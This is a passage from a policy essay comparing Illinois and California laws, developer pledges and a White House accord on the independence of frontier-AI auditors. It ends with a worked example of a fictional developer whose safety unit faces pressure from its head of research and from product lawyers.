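The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce them. Even the smallest developer covered by the Act earns about $1.4 million a day. A $1 million fine could not deter a developer from seeking the $10 million gain in the example above, however good the auditor. The Act would have to deter developers mainly through the consequences of an unfavourable report, such as lost customers or a lawsuit.

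The Act also makes detection more likely by protecting staff. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for concerns, send monthly updates to whoever reported a concern and give their directors a quarterly summary. Employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents can also call a hotline run by the attorney general. A researcher whose manager has suppressed a finding could therefore report it outside the company, at least if it concerned a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Research on lost jobs or on chatbots' effects on distressed users mostly falls outside this definition.

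### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California adopted two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out or sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The bill's definition of independence is much broader than the one in Illinois. An auditor may not audit its own work or have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though it may accept a reasonable fee. An evaluator that has helped a developer write its safety policy, as METR does for some companies, might therefore be unable to audit how well that policy works.

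The law also bars auditors from assigning anyone who has worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and bars individuals from seeking a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that clause, so an auditor can apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. The clause was one of the more useful ones, because the hope of being hired was what appeared to sway the bank analysts studied by Horton and colleagues.

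The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The report must list material gaps in the evidence or access, so a company's directors could at least learn what its managers withheld. An auditor that breaks the rules gets a chance to correct the problem, after which it can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general. A developer that pressured its auditor would face no penalty under this law.

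The second law lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints the final text, which gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop the criteria. Designated organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate that does not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the organisations are free of "operational or management dependence" on those companies.

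The law does not settle what counts as operational dependence, so the agency will have to decide. An evaluator that could not test a model without the developer's free credits might well count as dependent, while one that uses them only to save money might not. The law requires each organisation to report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but not to publish individual assessments.

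Developers may still have a reason to hire a designated organisation. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This could encourage developers to commission audits, but also to prefer auditors whose reports would help them in court.

### What developers have promised without a law

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The agreements that OpenAI signed in November and METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic show how such promises can work in practice. The developers choose the evaluators and negotiate what to show them, and some evaluators, unlike METR, charge a fee. No public document specifies a penalty for a developer that withdraws access.

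Assessors who spend months in an office may notice things that no document would reveal, such as researchers falling silent when a certain manager joins a call. However, their assignments concern models and safeguards. OpenAI's limits on staff contact with assessors also make it harder for assessors to learn that someone has pressured the safety unit.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies in less detail. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all three. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding.

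The accord's wording, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls both the auditor and the committee "independent" without defining the term, and does not mention fees or publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Presumably each company can choose its own. The most useful part for safety researchers is the committee, which is to receive reports directly from internal teams as well as from outside auditors. A safety unit could then reach the directors without going through the head of research. But the accord deals with controls on models, so a company could comply fully while its product staff rewrote the unit's papers.

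| Arrangement | Test of independence | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who sees the report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest in either direction | Developer | Public and state, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California AB 1405 | No relationship likely to impair judgement; limits on job moves and self-review | Company under audit | That company | Auditor can lose registration |
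| California SB 813 | No operational or management dependence | Company, if it wants an assessment | Not specified | Organisation can lose designation |
| Embedded evaluators | Set by each agreement and the evaluator's own rules | Developer chooses; some evaluators take no fee | Public in some cases, with redactions | None known |
| White House accord | "Independent", undefined | Company, presumably | Board committee | None |

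The developer chooses the auditor in all of these arrangements. A developer could reduce its influence over the auditor by letting a board committee make the appointment for three years at a fixed fee, and by publishing the reason for any early dismissal.

### How thorough an audit should be

The most detailed proposal for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and his colleagues. They call for outsiders with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and propose four levels of assurance. The levels range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks using methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and his colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

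Such levels of assurance would show readers how thoroughly the auditor had looked, which the word "audited" does not. A higher level raises the chance of detection in the deterrence condition. An auditor who reads only the documents a developer selects will rarely find a breach the developer wants to hide, and should not get the same label as one who can search for breaches. Readers also need to know who picked the auditor, which the level does not show.

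Developers and business groups can object to the cost. If a yearly audit cost $3 million (an invented figure), the smallest developer covered by the Illinois law would spend 0.6% of its revenue on it. The safety unit's time may matter more, because the people who can answer an auditor's questions would otherwise be testing the next model. This objection becomes stronger if several states require separate audits. Illinois has partly anticipated it by letting developers comply through an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify because it imposes no requirements.

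Reading rooms and limits on copying protect trade secrets, but they also make the auditor's work hard to check. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that mature auditing professions rely on documentation that another professional can reproduce. An auditor who may not take notes out of the building can't provide such documentation. California requires registered auditors to keep the documents behind their findings for ten years, which could clash with a developer's ban on removing them. The developer could instead keep the auditor's files in a sealed archive that a second auditor may open.

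The lack of qualified auditors may be the most serious obstacle. Malackowski and Malackowski point out that Illinois has no licence, register or professional board for the auditors it now requires. Large accounting firms can check a company against its own written rules but do not yet know how to combine this with knowledge of frontier models. Specialised evaluators have that knowledge, but they mostly test models, and many do research with the companies they would have to audit.

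They go too far in saying that Illinois forbids such research relationships. The Act forbids a financial interest, and it is unclear whether joint research or free credits would count as one. The two men also co-founded a company that offers AI assurance, so they would benefit if legislators created the profession they describe. Their point about the shortage is still valid. California's register will help customers find auditors, but it opens a year after the first Illinois audits are due and will not train new auditors.

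At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the register "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. The final law allows for this gap by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The lack of standards is a stronger reason to be cautious about what early audits prove than to delay them, since auditors can hardly develop good standards without auditing anyone. Ordinary auditors could start with the separation itself, because checking who edited a draft or set a bonus takes no knowledge of machine learning.

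### One assessment from start to finish

An invented developer has a 40-person safety unit that reports to the head of research. The unit's staff receive part of their pay in shares, and the product legal team clears their drafts. An outside evaluator also tests the developer's models. It takes no fee, uses free credits and accepts redactions. The developer makes four claims on its website:

- Its safety researchers do not report to the product business.
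- An unpaid, independent evaluator has tested its latest model.
- Redactions removed nothing important to the evaluator's conclusions.
- Its safety researchers are free to publish what they find.

An assessor with access to the company's documents would go through the five routes of influence in turn.

| Route | What is separated | What is not | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The unit does not report to sales | Its boss also has to deliver new models | The boss's targets and the rules for dismissing the unit's leader |
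| Money | The evaluator takes no fee | The unit's budget, its shares and the evaluator's credits | Pay plan, refused computing requests and access agreement |
| Staff | The evaluator employs its own assessors | Promotions in the unit; past jobs at the developer | Promotion records and the evaluator's dated list of ties |
| Data | The unit can search the logs itself | The evaluator sees only what the developer supplies | List of requests, with the answer to each |
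| Drafts | The evaluator writes its own report | Product lawyers clear the unit's drafts; the developer redacts the evaluator's | Every version with comments, and the redaction clause |

The organisation chart shows that the safety research unit is outside the product business, but the unit reports to the head of research. That person's targets include launching two models by June, with a bonus of $300,000 for meeting the date. The head of research therefore stands to lose the bonus if the unit finds a reason to delay a launch, and can also dismiss the unit's leader without asking anyone.

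Members of the unit hold shares worth $600,000 on average. A finding that cut the share price by 5% would cost the average member $30,000, which is noticeable but probably matters less than keeping the job. The head of research refused three of the unit's 20 requests for computing power without giving reasons, so the assessor cannot tell whether the refused studies were weak or unwelcome. The evaluator has $4 million in donations and uses credits worth $500,000 at public prices, so the credits make up a ninth of its total resources. It could raise that money elsewhere, but only the developer can permit it to test unreleased models.

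The developer's head of research approves promotions in its safety unit. The person who led the evaluator's latest test had left that unit eight months earlier, and the evaluator's published report does not mention the earlier job. California's new rule would bar this person from a covered audit of the same subject, but the financial test in Illinois would not if the person had kept no shares.

The evaluator asked for 12 sets of records and received nine. Two of the missing sets concerned safety tests that the developer had stopped early. The evaluator's agreement does not let it check whether the nine sets it received are complete, and its report mentions none of this.

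The unit submitted 25 drafts last year. The product lawyers cleared 18 without changes, changed five and never answered on the remaining two. In three of the five, they removed a customer's name or a detail that could help an attacker. In the other two, they replaced "fails" with "sometimes struggles", which protected no sensitive information. Those two edits are direct evidence of sponsor influence. The two unanswered drafts may be evidence too, depending on what they contain and whether anyone can explain the delay.

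The first claim is reliable within its scope, but it does not mean that the unit is free from pressure to launch. The second is true of fees and ownership, but a reader would still want to know about the credits, the missing records and the lead tester's old job before giving the word "independent" much weight. The third is a reliable report of the evaluator's opinion if the evaluator says so in its own text, but it does not cover records the evaluator never received. The fourth is false because the unit needs the consent of lawyers who work for the product side.

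A reader without access to the documents could establish much less. If the developer has published neither its review rules nor the number of drafts it stopped, it is sensible to treat the fourth claim as unproven and not to count the absence of alarming papers as evidence of safety.

The most valuable change is to have a lawyer outside the product business review the drafts instead of the product lawyers, on limited grounds and to a deadline. The evaluator would also get an unconditional right to publish its overall conclusions. This costs almost nothing, and it comes first because the product side can currently block any finding, however well the company protects the work behind it.

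Second, the developer should pay an outside auditor to compare all versions of every draft each year, check them against a dated list of studies and report to a committee of the board. With only 25 drafts, the auditor could check them all instead of a sample, and would very likely find an improper edit that left a trace. The auditor would still miss private phone calls unless researchers reported them. This audit should take priority over adding rules about the chain of command, because bias persisted at the non-sanctioned banks, which had such rules but no outside monitor, although they also lacked other parts of the settlement.

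The third repair gives the board committee the final say over the unit leader's appointment, pay and dismissal, and over the unit's budget. It would take longer to arrange, and part-time directors may follow the head of research's advice anyway. Replacing the staff's shares with cash would cost $24 million and do less, since everyone would still depend on the same employer. The evaluator can deal with two smaller problems itself by publishing the value of its credits and keeping recent employees of the developer off its assessments.

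If the developer writes these repairs into its published framework, then from 2028 the Illinois auditor will have to check whether the developer follows them in its work on catastrophic risks. The developer could still drop them, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.
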